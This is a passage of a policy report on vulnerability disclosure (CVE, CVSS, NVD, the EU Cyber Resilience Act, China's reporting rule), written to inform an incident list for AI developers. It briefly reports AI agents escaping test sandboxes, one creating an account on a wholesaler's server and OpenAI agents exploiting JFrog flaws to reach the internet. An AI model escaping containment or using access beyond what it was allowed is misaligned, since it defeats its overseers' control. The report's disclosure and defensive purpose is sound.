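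Details that could help attackers should be released in stages. If an agent escaped through a previously unknown flaw in widely used software, the software's maker should receive the full description first. In the meantime, other developers can protect themselves by following a simpler instruction, such as to disconnect the software from the internet, and they can get the technical explanation once a fix is available.

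The hardest choice is what to share with developers in rival countries. An American company may not want to tell a Chinese competitor what its unreleased model can do, and export controls could restrict some technical details. But an agent that escapes from a Chinese laboratory could enter the same retailer's server as one from California. Simple warnings, such as a notice to check a certain setting, reveal very little and could go to everyone. Fuller accounts of a model's behaviour would probably stay within a smaller group of countries unless governments agreed on a body they all trusted.

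### Limiting who sees a warning

Cybersecurity teams already have the Traffic Light Protocol, a simple set of coloured labels that senders put on information to show recipients whom they may share it with. Its purpose is to encourage sharing, according to CISA's *Information Sharing and Awareness*, since people share more readily when they can control the audience. The current version, from 2022, has four colours and a stricter form of amber.

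The table applies the labels to the wholesaler's case.

| Label | Who may see the information | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who receive it | Details of the account the agent created, for the wholesaler's security contact |
| Amber, strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Transcript extracts showing how the agent reasoned, for other developers' safety teams |
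| Amber | The same, plus the recipient's clients who need to know | The faulty machines and dates, for the evaluator to pass to its clients |
| Green | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public | A method for finding unintended connections, for all developers and evaluators |
| Clear | Anyone | The public account of the cause and the fix |

Separate labels let the developer send each piece when it is ready. By 23 March the developer knows the test machine was online by mistake, so it can send the amber notice to the evaluator's other clients that day, eight weeks before the full report is due.

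The labels have no legal force of their own. A recipient who ignores one may lose the sender's trust, but can be penalized only under a contract or a statute. A court can also order disclosure despite a label. Members of a hub would therefore need to agree in writing to respect the labels, and a government relay would need an exemption from public-records requests.

Senders can also be too cautious. If a developer marks its warning red and sends it to a rival's head of security, that person can't pass it to the engineers who run the test machines. The sender would have to relax the label before anyone could make the check.

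## How the CVE system records software vulnerabilities

Two companies can compare warnings only if they can tell whether the warnings concern the same flaw. In the 1990s, users of security tools often couldn't tell, and CVE began giving flaws shared identifiers to solve this problem. Other databases now use these identifiers to link flaws to severity scores, fixes and evidence of attacks.

### One flaw under three names

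In the late 1990s MITRE was checking its own network with tools from several companies, each of which used its own names for flaws. Mann and Christey (1999), in *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities*, compared how three sources described a 1991 flaw that let outsiders into a shared file system. A commercial database listed it as "nfs-guess", while a scanning tool called it "NFS file handle guessing check". A public advisory covered it together with other flaws under the title "SunOS NFS Jumbo and fsirand Patches". An engineer had to read all three descriptions to discover that they overlapped.

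Counting flaws was just as hard. The scanning tool ran 13 checks on that type of file system, while two databases returned 20 and 4 entries, so nobody could tell how many flaws existed. In Route Fifty's *CVE* (2009), Christey recalled a tool that claimed to scan for 400 flaws but covered about as many distinct problems as one that claimed 200. *A Progress Report on the CVE Initiative* (Martin, Christey and Baker) shows about a dozen organisations using different names for the same flaw in 1998.

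Matching the names directly would have required maintaining a translation between every pair of databases. The number of pairs grows as it does for direct contacts between AI developers: n databases would need n(n − 1)/2 translations, or 190 for 20 databases. With a shared list, 20 databases would need only 20 translations, one for each. Mann and Christey accepted that some precision would be lost, because one database's entry might cover several flaws on the list.

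"Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities", the 1999 MITRE paper that proposed CVE, argues that each entry should have only a unique name and a description long enough to tell it from the others, because every extra field would give people something else to disagree about. MITRE had already failed to find a workable way to record even which operating systems a flaw affected. The paper argues that security specialists could list flaws before agreeing how to classify them, just as chemists had a list of the known elements more than 80 years before Mendeleev published his periodic table.

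MITRE launched the public list in September 1999 with 321 entries, according to the CVE Program's *History*. By its tenth anniversary, the list had more than 38,000 entries.

### Log4Shell, from private report to patch

Log4j is a free software library that Java programs use to keep logs. By 2021, companies had built it into a huge range of products. That November, Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba Cloud's security team found that an outsider could take over a server by getting it to log certain text. The flaw, known as Log4Shell, has the identifier CVE-2021-44228.

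Chen reported it privately on 24 November to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j. This began a coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. Everyone involved keeps the flaw secret during an embargo while the supplier prepares a fix.

The CVE programme does not set the length of an embargo or require any particular disclosure policy, so the finder and the supplier have to agree on a date, sometimes through an intermediary. CIRCL (2026), a computer security response team in Luxembourg, describes how it receives reports, helps the people who made them, contacts affected organisations and negotiates the timing. When somebody only asks MITRE for an identifier, MITRE leaves this coordination to the finder and the supplier.

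On 26 November Apache reserved the identifier. It could do this itself because it is a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation that the programme allows to assign identifiers and publish records. A reserved identifier has no public details, but it lets the finder, the supplier and anyone else who already knows about the flaw refer to it in the same way. The supplier can also include the identifier in its first announcement.

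The embargo failed on 9 December, when details of the flaw and working attack code appeared online. Apache published the CVE record the next day, by which time it also had a fix. Under the CVE Program's current *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), an authority that discloses one of its own identifiers should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. If someone else discloses the identifier first, the authority should publish the record within 72 hours of finding out.

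The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, then added details to the record. Its analysts typically add a severity score, the weakness type and a list of affected products that scanning software can read. They gave Log4Shell a score of 10.0, the highest possible. NVD has since struggled to keep up with the number of new records.

CISA added Log4Shell to its catalogue of flaws known to be exploited on 10 December and gave federal agencies until 24 December to deal with it. Patching was slow because many organisations had Log4j only inside other companies' products and did not know it was there. CVE rules allow only one identifier when several products contain the same vulnerable code, so an administrator could look for affected products by searching every supplier's announcements for one number. The administrator still had to install the fixes, and NIST points out that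 neither MITRE nor the numbering authorities help with patching.

Apache's first fix was incomplete, and on 14 December the remaining weakness received its own identifier, CVE-2021-45046. In such cases, the current rules let an authority either assign a new identifier or keep using the original one.

### The fields of the Log4Shell record

The first seven rows of the table come from the CVE record itself. NVD and CISA added the last two.

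| Field | Entry for Log4Shell | Do the current rules require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2021-44228 | Yes |
| State and dates | Published; reserved 26 November 2021, published 10 December 2021 | Set by the record format |
| Assigning authority | Apache Software Foundation | Set by the record format |
| Affected product | Apache Log4j2, from version 2.0-beta9 until the fix | Yes, at least one product |
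| Type of weakness | Three types, including improper input validation | Yes, though an authority can add it later if it can't yet tell |
| Description | A short account of what an attacker could do and under what conditions | Yes, in English |
| Public reference | Apache's security page for Log4j | Yes, at least one |
| Severity | 10.0 out of 10 | No |
| Known exploitation | Yes, since 10 December 2021 | No |

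This is more than the name and description that Mann and Christey proposed, but it is still short. The technical detail is usually in the public reference. That reference must appear before the record or at the same time, because a CVE record can't by itself be a flaw's first public disclosure. The list is therefore an index to flaws disclosed elsewhere.

### Who runs the programme

The CVE Board sets the programme's direction and approves its rules. MITRE, as Secretariat, supports the board and runs the infrastructure. CISA sponsors the programme, so CVE depends heavily on one government's money.

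Two "top-level roots", MITRE and CISA, sit below the board. A root recruits, trains and supervises numbering authorities in a particular area. The CVE Program lists five roots under MITRE: Google, Red Hat, the French company Thales, and the security bodies INCIBE (Spain) and JPCERT/CC (Japan). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, became another in November 2025. ENISA reports that it now supervises 20 numbering authorities, eight of which moved from MITRE.

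The numbering authorities do most of the everyday work of recording vulnerabilities. ENISA counted 510 of them from 42 countries. Many are software suppliers, but others are research groups, national response teams or companies that run bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws. An authority can act only within a scope that its root has approved, such as "Supplier X's products only".

If a product's supplier is not a numbering authority, the finder or the supplier can apply to an authority of last resort, a role that MITRE also performs. MITRE asks for at least the type of problem, the supplier, the product and version, a description and a public reference.

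Suppliers get the first chance to assign identifiers to flaws in their own products. This is practical because they know the code best, but it also lets a company judge whether its own product has an embarrassing flaw. The programme relies on the dispute process to correct suppliers that judge badly.

### What qualifies for an identifier

The programme defines a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, that is, to read, change or block something they shouldn't. The definition also covers conditions that let someone violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". A fault with no effect on security should not get an identifier.

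The flaw must be public, or the authority must expect it to become public. The product should also have been publicly available at some point. An authority can't refuse an identifier only because the product runs in the cloud or uses AI.

Under the rules, whether a configuration mistake counts as a vulnerability depends on who made it. The authority should normally count a product's unsafe default settings as a vulnerability. It should not count an authorised user's change from a safe setting to an unsafe one if the supplier has documented the risk. The open connections on Irregular's test machines would probably not have qualified, because those machines were not a public product.

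Authorities count flaws by asking whether developers could fix them independently. Two errors that cause harm only in combination count as one vulnerability. Two flaws that need separate fixes normally get separate identifiers, even if the same person finds both on the same day. When an authority can't tell, it should assign only one identifier.

These rules leave plenty of room for judgement. If an authority can't decide whether something is a vulnerability, it should assign an identifier anyway, so that people can discuss the problem. This produces some entries that later prove mistaken, but withholding identifiers in doubtful cases would leave some real flaws without a common name.

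### Disputes and rejections

A finder may report a flaw that the supplier says does not exist. If the flaw is already public, and the supplier's numbering authority refuses to assign an identifier or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a root must decide whether there is a vulnerability. If the root agrees with the finder, it must have another authority assign the identifier within 72 hours of learning of the refusal.

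While the flaw is still secret, the finder has to go through the dispute process. A supplier may also accept that a flaw exists but decline to give it a number. MITRE reports that this is common among suppliers with a "bug bar", who number only flaws above a certain level of risk. The finder can then ask an authority of last resort for a number. Since the August 2026 revision of the rules, the finder no longer needs to open a dispute first.

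The same revision made it harder for suppliers to use contracts to keep flaws off the list. A numbering authority must let people request an identifier without accepting terms that would prevent its assignment or publication. Otherwise, the authority loses its right to be the first to decide whether to assign one.

Most disputes reach MITRE after publication, often because the supplier had no security process or because messages did not get through. An authority can mark a record as "disputed" and must explain why, so readers see both the entry and the objection. It can also reject a published record if there was no vulnerability or if two records describe the same one. It must explain the rejection, which helps anyone who has already used the identifier in their own files. It must also reject identifiers that it reserved but never used.

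### Types of weakness

CVE lists individual flaws in particular products. Its companion, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), lists the types of mistake that cause them. Log4Shell, for example, is one entry in CVE, and its record lists three CWE types. One of these, "improper input validation" (CWE-20), has caused many thousands of flaws.

MITRE also maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the kind of classification that Mann and Christey thought could wait until the community had a simple list of vulnerabilities. A company can use CWE to see which mistakes its programmers make most often, and a researcher can use it to look for the same mistake in other products.

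CWE also helps when standards change. Sending data without encryption was once normal, but people have come to regard it as a vulnerability. The CVE rules give the example of a 2020 entry for a product that did this.

### Scoring a sandbox flaw

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, owns it. Analysts choose a value for each of the eight metrics in the base score and write their choices as a string called a vector. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* lists the numerical weight of each value for every metric except Scope, whose values have no weights.

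Suppose a flaw in sandbox software lets a program inside take full control of the computer outside. Its vector could be AV:L/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N/S:C/C:H/I:H/A:H.

| Metric | Value | Meaning for this flaw | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Local | The attacker can already run programs on the machine | 0.55 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low | The attack works without special conditions | 0.77 |
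| Privileges required (PR) | Low | An ordinary account is enough | 0.68 |
| User interaction (UI) | None | Nobody else has to click or approve anything | 0.85 |
| Scope (S) | Changed | The damage extends beyond the sandbox | Selects the formula |
| Confidentiality (C) | High | The attacker can read everything | 0.56 |
| Integrity (I) | High | The attacker can change anything | 0.56 |
| Availability (A) | High | The attacker can shut the system down | 0.56 |

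NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the formula, which combines the potential harm with the ease of attack:

1. **Combine the three kinds of harm:** 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) = 0.9148.
2. **Calculate impact for a changed Scope:** 7.52 × (0.9148 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.9148 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 6.048.
3. **Calculate exploitability:** 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.68 × 0.85 = 2.012.
4. **Add the two and multiply by 1.08:** (6.048 + 2.012) × 1.08 = 8.705.
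5. **Round up to one decimal place:** 8.8.

The formula caps the total at 10, which makes no difference here. CVSS then always rounds up to one decimal place, so 8.705 becomes 8.8. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are rated "high", and anything above that is "critical".

The Scope metric identifies this flaw as an escape. Every component falls under a security authority, which controls access to it. The sandbox controls what programs inside it may do, and the host computer's operating system controls the files outside. Scope is unchanged if the attacker gains extra powers only within the sandbox, but it changes if the attacker uses a flaw in the sandbox to read the host's files, because the damage then extends beyond the sandbox's authority.

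If Scope were unchanged and every other value stayed the same, the score would be 7.8. The extra point comes from a different impact formula, the multiplication by 1.08 and a higher weight for an attack that needs an ordinary account (0.68 instead of 0.62).

The base score may understate the danger to someone who tests AI agents. The "local" value lowers the score because an outside attacker would first have to get a program onto the machine. If an attacker could exploit the same flaw across a network, the score would be 9.9. An agent under test already has local access because its operator put it there. Organisations can adjust CVSS scores for their own circumstances, and testing AI agents would be a good reason to do so.

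### What CVSS 4.0 changed

FIRST published version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) in November 2023 and removed the Scope metric, which different suppliers had applied inconsistently. Analysts now rate harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to other systems, whereas version 3.1 has one set of three ratings for both. A sandbox escape that barely affects the sandbox but severely harms the host can now be rated low for the sandbox and high for the host.

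Version 4.0 also adds a metric for conditions that must exist before an attack can work, and it distinguishes attacks that need a user's deliberate action from those that need only ordinary use of the system. FIRST had experts rank groups of vectors by severity and built the scores from those rankings, rather than using a short formula like the one above.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* has four groups of metrics. The base group describes the flaw itself, the threat group covers what attackers are doing with it, and the environmental group covers the user's own systems. The supplemental group adds information without changing the score. If nobody fills in the threat and environmental groups, the calculation uses worst-case values for both, according to FIRST (2023). Many 4.0 scores may therefore overstate the risk to a particular user.

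Even a carefully assigned severity score doesn't measure how likely a flaw is to be exploited. Attackers may use a flaw rated 6.5 every day and never use one rated 9.8.

### The catalogue of exploited flaws

CISA fills part of that gap with its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. It created the catalogue in 2021 under CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a binding order to civilian federal agencies. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for an entry:

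- the flaw has a CVE identifier
- there is reliable evidence that attackers have actually used it
- users have something clear they can do about it, such as installing an update

The last condition keeps the catalogue practical but makes it incomplete. The catalogue might not include a flaw that attackers are using if the flaw has no fix. A flaw without a CVE identifier can't be listed.

In June 2026 CISA replaced the 2021 order with *BOD 26-04* (2026). An agency's deadline for fixing a flaw now depends on four things: whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack would give the attacker partial or total control. CVSS scores are not a factor. Agencies have three days to fix the most urgent flaws, according to SecurityWeek. They can leave less risky ones until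 later.

Agencies have until 7 December 2026, 180 days after the order's release, to start meeting the new deadlines. CISA says it publishes answers to the last three questions for every CVE identifier. The security company VulnCheck found that only 45.8% of identifiers had this information, and it expects agencies to fill in much of the rest themselves.

In some cases the order also requires agencies to check whether an attacker got in before they installed the fix (CISA, 2026), because a patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside.

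### What the list leaves out

A CVE record describes a weakness in software, not the attacks that exploit it. The Log4Shell record would look the same whether attackers had used the flaw against one company or 10,000. CISA's catalogue adds that somebody has exploited a flaw, but it does not list the victims or describe what happened to them. A record for the JFrog flaw that let OpenAI's agents onto the internet in July would identify the software and the fixed version, but it would have no field for naming Hugging Face or describing what the agents did there.

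CVE is a voluntary programme, so the list also depends on people choosing to disclose flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw can keep quiet about it, and a supplier can fix one in a routine update without mentioning it. The rules recommend, but do not require, that numbering authorities disclose flaws that could cause significant harm or that other people need to act on. Authorities must not assign identifiers to flaws that they expect to stay secret, so those flaws do not appear on the list.

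MITRE acknowledges that, in the past, no outside party requested identifiers for some important vulnerabilities. It can sometimes assign them itself once a flaw is public. The board can remove an authority that seriously or repeatedly breaks the rules, but it cannot remove a supplier that never joined. CISA's orders require federal agencies to fix flaws already on the list, but don't require anyone to report new ones.

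## Where the CVE system strains and what compulsion adds

### The April 2025 funding scare

The US government nearly let the CVE programme's funding lapse in April 2025. MITRE warned the programme's board on 15 April that its contract to run the list would expire the next day, and CISA extended the contract at the last minute. According to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* (2025), the contract was worth $57.8 million and the extension was for 11 months. CISA did not say what would happen after that. Several board members announced a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, through which they hoped to move the programme out of one government's control.

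The second funding crisis feared for March 2026 did not happen. The CVE board heard in January that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to minutes quoted by longform.social (2026). CISA and MITRE then renegotiated the contract to remove its expiry date. *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (Brumfield, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said the money appeared to have moved from discretionary spending to a protected line in CISA's budget. But the board had not seen the new contract, according to ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa*, so outsiders can't judge how secure the arrangement is.

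CISA has kept control, which disappointed some of the Foundation's supporters. A commentator in Energy Central's *The good news is CISA will probably keep paying* believed governments and companies had promised the Foundation enough money to pay MITRE for a bigger programme, but gave no figures. In September 2026 CISA published a plan for a "Quality Era". SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) reports that one proposed measure of success is the number of conflicts of interest the programme identifies and resolves. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck said in Starks's *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (2026) that the programme could already measure many of the proposed indicators but does not share them publicly.

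Congress may write CISA's role in the CVE programme into law. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a plan to attach the measure to the annual defence bill, which was still before the Senate in early December. Officials have warned that rigid rules could make the programme harder to adapt (DiMolfetta, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, 2026). A statute could guarantee that the list continues, specify who pays for it, and leave the technical rules to the board. An AI list would need the same guarantee from the start, because developers will not build their checks around a service that might disappear when a contract ends.

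### European and decentralised lists

Two alternatives appeared within weeks of the scare. In April 2025 CIRCL, the Luxembourg response team, launched GCVE, a decentralised system in which independent authorities issue numbers without asking a central body. Existing CVE entries keep their numbers and gain a prefix. In May ENISA opened the European Vulnerability Database, which an EU law had already required. It assigns its own identifiers to flaws and shows the matching CVE numbers.

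Neither ENISA's database nor GCVE has replaced CVE, and ENISA has become more involved in the American-funded programme since opening its database. The alternatives would still give European users a working list if US funding stopped, but they bring back the old problem of one flaw having several names. GCVE's prefix avoids this for flaws that already have a CVE number, but two authorities could still give the same new flaw different numbers.

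### More than 100,000 records in a year

Suppliers and researchers published more than twice as many CVE records in the first 11 months of 2026 as in all of 2025. The totals below are sums of the monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*.

| Year | CVE records published | Change from the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,647 | – |
| 2023 | 28,312 | +15% |
| 2024 | 39,718 | +40% |
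| 2025 | 47,801 | +20% |
| 2026, to 5 December | 109,348 | +129% already |

Other CVE counts differ slightly. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had reached 100,222 on 13 November, while the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning.

If December matches November's daily rate, the year will end with about 124,000 CVE records, more than forecasters expected. In June, FIRST predicted about 66,000, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). Its February forecast had a 90% confidence interval with an upper end near 118,000, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026).

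### How much of the rise comes from AI

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what his company is seeing to AI-assisted searching. The timing supports his view, since monthly records rose from 5,649 in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, to 17,223 in November. Large suppliers also report finding far more flaws in their own code. According to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026), Google fixed 433 flaws in one update of its Chrome browser in July, up from 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier, and its own staff had reported 401 of the 433.

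But nobody can count AI-found flaws exactly, because finders don't have to say how they found them. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with only 442 CVE records up to 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. If AI is responsible for most of the rise, other companies and researchers must have found most of those flaws.

Changes in record-keeping also inflate the totals. Help Net Security notes that GitHub and VulnCheck have been adding old flaws that nobody had listed. The 40% rise in 2024 came partly from the Linux maintainers, who joined the programme that February and began assigning CVE numbers to thousands of fixes.

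If records had grown by 20%, as they did in 2025, this year's total would have been about 57,000. The number published so far is already about 52,000 higher, and that excess is nearly half of all the records published. It is only a rough guide to AI's share of the year's records. Some of the excess is backfilling, so the share could be somewhat below half, though it would be higher if AI also found many of the flaws in the first 57,000.

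Finding flaws has become much faster than checking and fixing them. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November, according to the company's public disclosure dashboard. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 94.2% of those to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, many of them without an outside review, and knew of only 629 that maintainers had fixed. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits the pace.

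Delay wastes work too. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) identified 18 flaws that had already been fixed when Anthropic reported them. Maintainers must also deal with bad reports from other people's tools. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, closed its bug bounty in January because AI-generated reports were overwhelming his team (Clubic, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, 2026).

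### The backlog at the National Vulnerability Database

The NVD was in trouble well before the surge. Its analysts are contractors, and their contract lapsed in February 2024. NIST had two years' notice but no replacement ready, and the database lacked adequate staff until late November, according to the Commerce Department inspector general's findings, reported in Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). CISA also stopped funding the database that year. The backlog of unprocessed records grew from about 13,000 in 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025.

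NIST analysts added details to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but this did not close the gap. They averaged about 3,500 records a month, one-fifth of the number published in November 2026. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference in April that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

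On 15 April, NIST (2026) stopped trying to process everything. The NVD still lists every CVE record, but analysts now give priority to three groups, as Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) explains:

- flaws in CISA's catalogue of those known to be exploited
- flaws in software that the federal government uses
- flaws in critical software, such as operating systems, web browsers and security tools

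NIST moved almost all the older backlog into a "not scheduled" category, so if it later reports a smaller backlog, part of the drop will come from the relabeling. Users can email to ask for a particular record, but NIST promises to act only as resources allow.

Security tools depend on the missing details. Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on software identifiers, told Starks that a large and growing share of new records lack a machine-readable product identifier. Without one, a company's scanner may miss a listed flaw in software the company owns.

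Part of the problem was waste. In May 2024, CISA had started its own programme to add details, and the inspector general found that it used the same contractor as NIST and often repeated NIST's work on the same flaws. In August, NIST asked for ideas on modernising the database (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

An AI incident list would start with far fewer reports than the CVE system has, but reports of near misses could still overwhelm it, especially if developers used AI to search their old logs. The office running the list should decide in advance which reports its staff will read first, and tell people which ones nobody has examined.

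### Scorers often disagree

CVSS severity scores are less precise than their decimal points suggest. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users and later asked 59 of them to score the same flaws again. Of those 59, 68% gave different severity ratings the second time.

Organisations also score the same vulnerability differently. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 07/08/2026* (2026) compares the choices of NIST analysts with those of VulDB, a private database that also assigns CVE numbers. The two matched on 70.9% of the score components, apparently 227 of 320 across 40 records. For CVE-2026-8112, they agreed on how an attack would work, but VulDB rated the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as low, while NIST rated all three as high. Under the standard formula, VulDB's choices give a score of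 6.3 ("medium") and NIST's give 8.8 ("high").

A supplier that scores flaws in its own product also has something to lose from a high score. Garrity compared ratings of the same flaws and found that Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while software maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity concludes that Claude exaggerates, which is plausible because maintainers know whether an attacker can reach the faulty code. But maintainers also have a reason to play down their own mistakes, and the two percentages aren't enough to tell how much of the gap comes from each tendency.

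Until April, NIST routinely gave each flaw a second severity score even when the numbering authority had supplied one. The inspector general had called this largely unnecessary because nearly 80% of submissions already came with a score. The complaint about cost is fair, but the second score was also a check on suppliers. Re-scoring a random sample would preserve some of that check at lower cost. AI developers would have at least as strong a reason as suppliers to rate their own breaches as minor, so someone else should review a sample of their ratings too.

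### Few listed flaws are exploited

Attackers use about 1.4% of listed flaws, a share that VulnCheck says has stayed stable. At that rate, they might eventually use about 240 of the 17,223 flaws published in November. A company that treated every high or critical rating as urgent would have had 7,995 urgent flaws that month, 46% of the total.

If the total number of flaws grows much larger, exploitation of a steady share of them still means more attacks. Clubic reports that VulnCheck added 1,363 flaws to its list of exploited ones this year. Google counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of this year, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to *Google* (Greig, 2026). CISA's catalogue had shown no rise as late as July. VulnCheck sells exploitation data and so benefits from concern about exploitation, but Google's count also suggests a rise.

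Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study patches and announcements and build working attacks on known flaws. VulnCheck saw the first attempt to exploit a flaw in a supermarket refrigerator controller 1 hour and 40 minutes after the details appeared in the NVD. Any list that publishes technical details before users can protect themselves now leaves them very little time to do so.

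### Flaws that suppliers leave out

Anthropic reports that some maintainers who received its findings released a fix without publishing an advisory. In July, CISA and its allies advised suppliers to avoid such silent fixes and to assign CVE numbers to flaws their own staff find, according to Help Net Security.

The CVE list may have large gaps. *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean* (Jericho, 2026) reports that VulnDB, a commercial database, holds more than 116,000 flaws with no CVE number. VulnDB also recorded about 4,000 fewer flaws in 2025 than CVE did, and Jericho infers that at least that many CVE entries that year were not distinct flaws. He wrote the piece for VulnDB's owner, which gains if people think the free CVE list is poor. But CVE can easily both miss flaws and include entries that are not distinct flaws, because hundreds of authorities apply the counting rules themselves.

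Ranking suppliers by their number of CVE records would be misleading. Linux has many partly because its maintainers assign CVE numbers to fixes that another supplier might never mention.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting a product's security. The duty covers hardware and software sold in the EU, including products already on the market. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026) explains that manufacturers do not have to report a dangerous flaw that nobody has exploited.

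ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out three steps:

1. **Early warning:** within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event.
2. **Notification:** within 72 hours of becoming aware, with general information and an initial assessment.
3. **Final report:** within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. For a severe incident, it is due one month after the 72-hour notification.

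Under the European Commission's guidance, a manufacturer counts as aware once a prompt initial assessment has made it reasonably certain. The manufacturer must also tell affected users, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* (2026). The American AI laws have no equivalent.

Manufacturers file through a single online platform that ENISA runs. The report goes first to a national response team, which passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is available. ENISA normally receives a copy at the same time.

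The early evidence is mostly about the reporting platform. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that companies had to type each notification into a web form because ENISA had not yet provided a way to file automatically. A manufacturer that picks the wrong national team may have to start again. The platform does not yet accept voluntary reports, including reports of near misses. No public figures appear to show how many reports manufacturers have filed or whether the duty has led to faster fixes.

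The Act is a poor fit for escaped AI agents. ENISA's guide describes an exploited vulnerability as one that a "malicious actor" is using. OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in JFrog's software in July, two months before the Act's reporting duty began. Had the duty applied, JFrog could have argued that the agents were not malicious actors because they were trying to complete a test. Even if that argument had failed, the duty would have fallen on JFrog as the manufacturer, and JFrog could have reported only what OpenAI had told it.

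### China's 48-hour rule

China has gone much further. Since 1 September 2021, it has required suppliers of network products to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) within 48 hours of learning of them, even if nobody has exploited the flaws and no fix exists.

| System | What suppliers must report | Deadline | First official recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
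| CVE | Nothing, since the programme is voluntary | None | None |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Exploited flaws and severe incidents | 24 hours for the first warning | National response team, normally with a copy to ENISA |
| China's 2021 rule | All flaws in their own products | 48 hours | MIIT |

The rule also forbids giving details of an undisclosed flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's supplier. A researcher in China could therefore warn an American software company about a flaw in its product, but not an American AI developer whose sandbox used the same product.

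In December 2021, Chinese media reported that MIIT had suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j that its researcher had privately reported to Apache the month before. The 48-hour duty falls on a product's supplier, and Alibaba did not make Log4j, so the punishment suggests that officials also wanted early notice from researchers.

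The rule's stated purpose is to prevent security risks, but critics think it also supplies China's hackers with flaws to exploit. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2022) said that greater use of previously unknown flaws by China-based attackers probably reflected the rule's first full year in effect. *Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), an Atlantic Council report, traced how reported flaws could reach Chinese intelligence. MIIT shares reports with China's national response team, whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency.

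This is good evidence that intelligence officers can see some of the reports, but weaker evidence that they use them in attacks, because neither work traces a particular flaw from a company's mandatory report to a break-in. China's attackers could have found more unknown flaws through their own research, hacking contests or private sellers. The US government also keeps some flaws secret for its own use, but it does not require every supplier to report new ones to it. Even without proof of misuse, a foreign company has good reason to hesitate before reporting an unfixed flaw to a ministry that shares reports with spies.

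### Keeping unfixed flaws in one place

Vulnerability reports can be stolen from a government even if it has no interest in using them for hacking. In 2023, dozens of security experts and organisations signed an open letter against the Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour reporting deadline. They warned that many agencies would gain access to a constantly updated collection of unfixed flaws, which spies and criminals would try to steal.

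The final Act keeps the deadline but reduces the danger somewhat. The early warning needs very little technical detail, and the authorities can delay passing on a report in exceptional circumstances. In some of those cases, ENISA at first receives only part of the report. Limiting the duty to exploited flaws also helps, because at least one attacker already knows about each one.

CISA's own record is a reason for caution. When its access keys leaked in May, the agency had no plan for that kind of incident and had to write one while responding. Replacing the keys took longer than it expected. A similar lapse at an office holding reports of unfixed flaws from every AI developer could expose all of those flaws at once.

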